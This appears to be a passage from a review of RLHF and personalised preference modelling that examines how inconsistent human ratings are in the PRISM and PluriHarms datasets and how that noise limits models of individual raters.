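Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of raters and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. This is too strong as a general rule, because the impossibility result of Chidambaram and colleagues applies only when each rater makes a single choice.

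### Labels that are not stable preferences

Personal models assume that a person's past answers predict their future ones. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (20 percent) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to identical exchanges in which the user says hello and the chatbot offers to help.

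Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 large differences between ratings of identical exchanges. They classified 25 of them, or 57 percent, as non-attitudes, answers people give because they have to, without having an opinion. Another 14 seemed to be judgments formed on the spot. For instance, one person rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 57 percent is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all the labels in PRISM, and it depends on the researchers' reading of each case.

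PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, has similar problems. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 29 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

The new verdicts may not be better. A rater who gives almost every prompt a very high score has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Removing inconsistent raters may also remove people who sincerely regard the prompts as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

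Unstable labels can be a bigger problem for personal models than for aggregate ones, because a personal model has fewer answers over which to average out the noise. Suppose 70 percent of answers to a question favour A, so an aggregate model that always predicts A is right 70 percent of the time. If 70 percent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, a personal model that repeats each person's last answer is always right. If instead everyone chooses A with a probability of 70 percent each time, the same personal model is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

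More careful personal models reduce this loss by staying close to the population's average until there is enough evidence that a person differs from it. They still cannot predict an answer that the person might change if asked again. In *DesignPref*, each designer judged each pair only once, and Peng and colleagues noticed that some designers changed their minds while deciding. Without repeated judgments, there is no way to tell how much of the personal models' 40 percent error comes from tastes they failed to learn and how much comes from choices the designers would not repeat.
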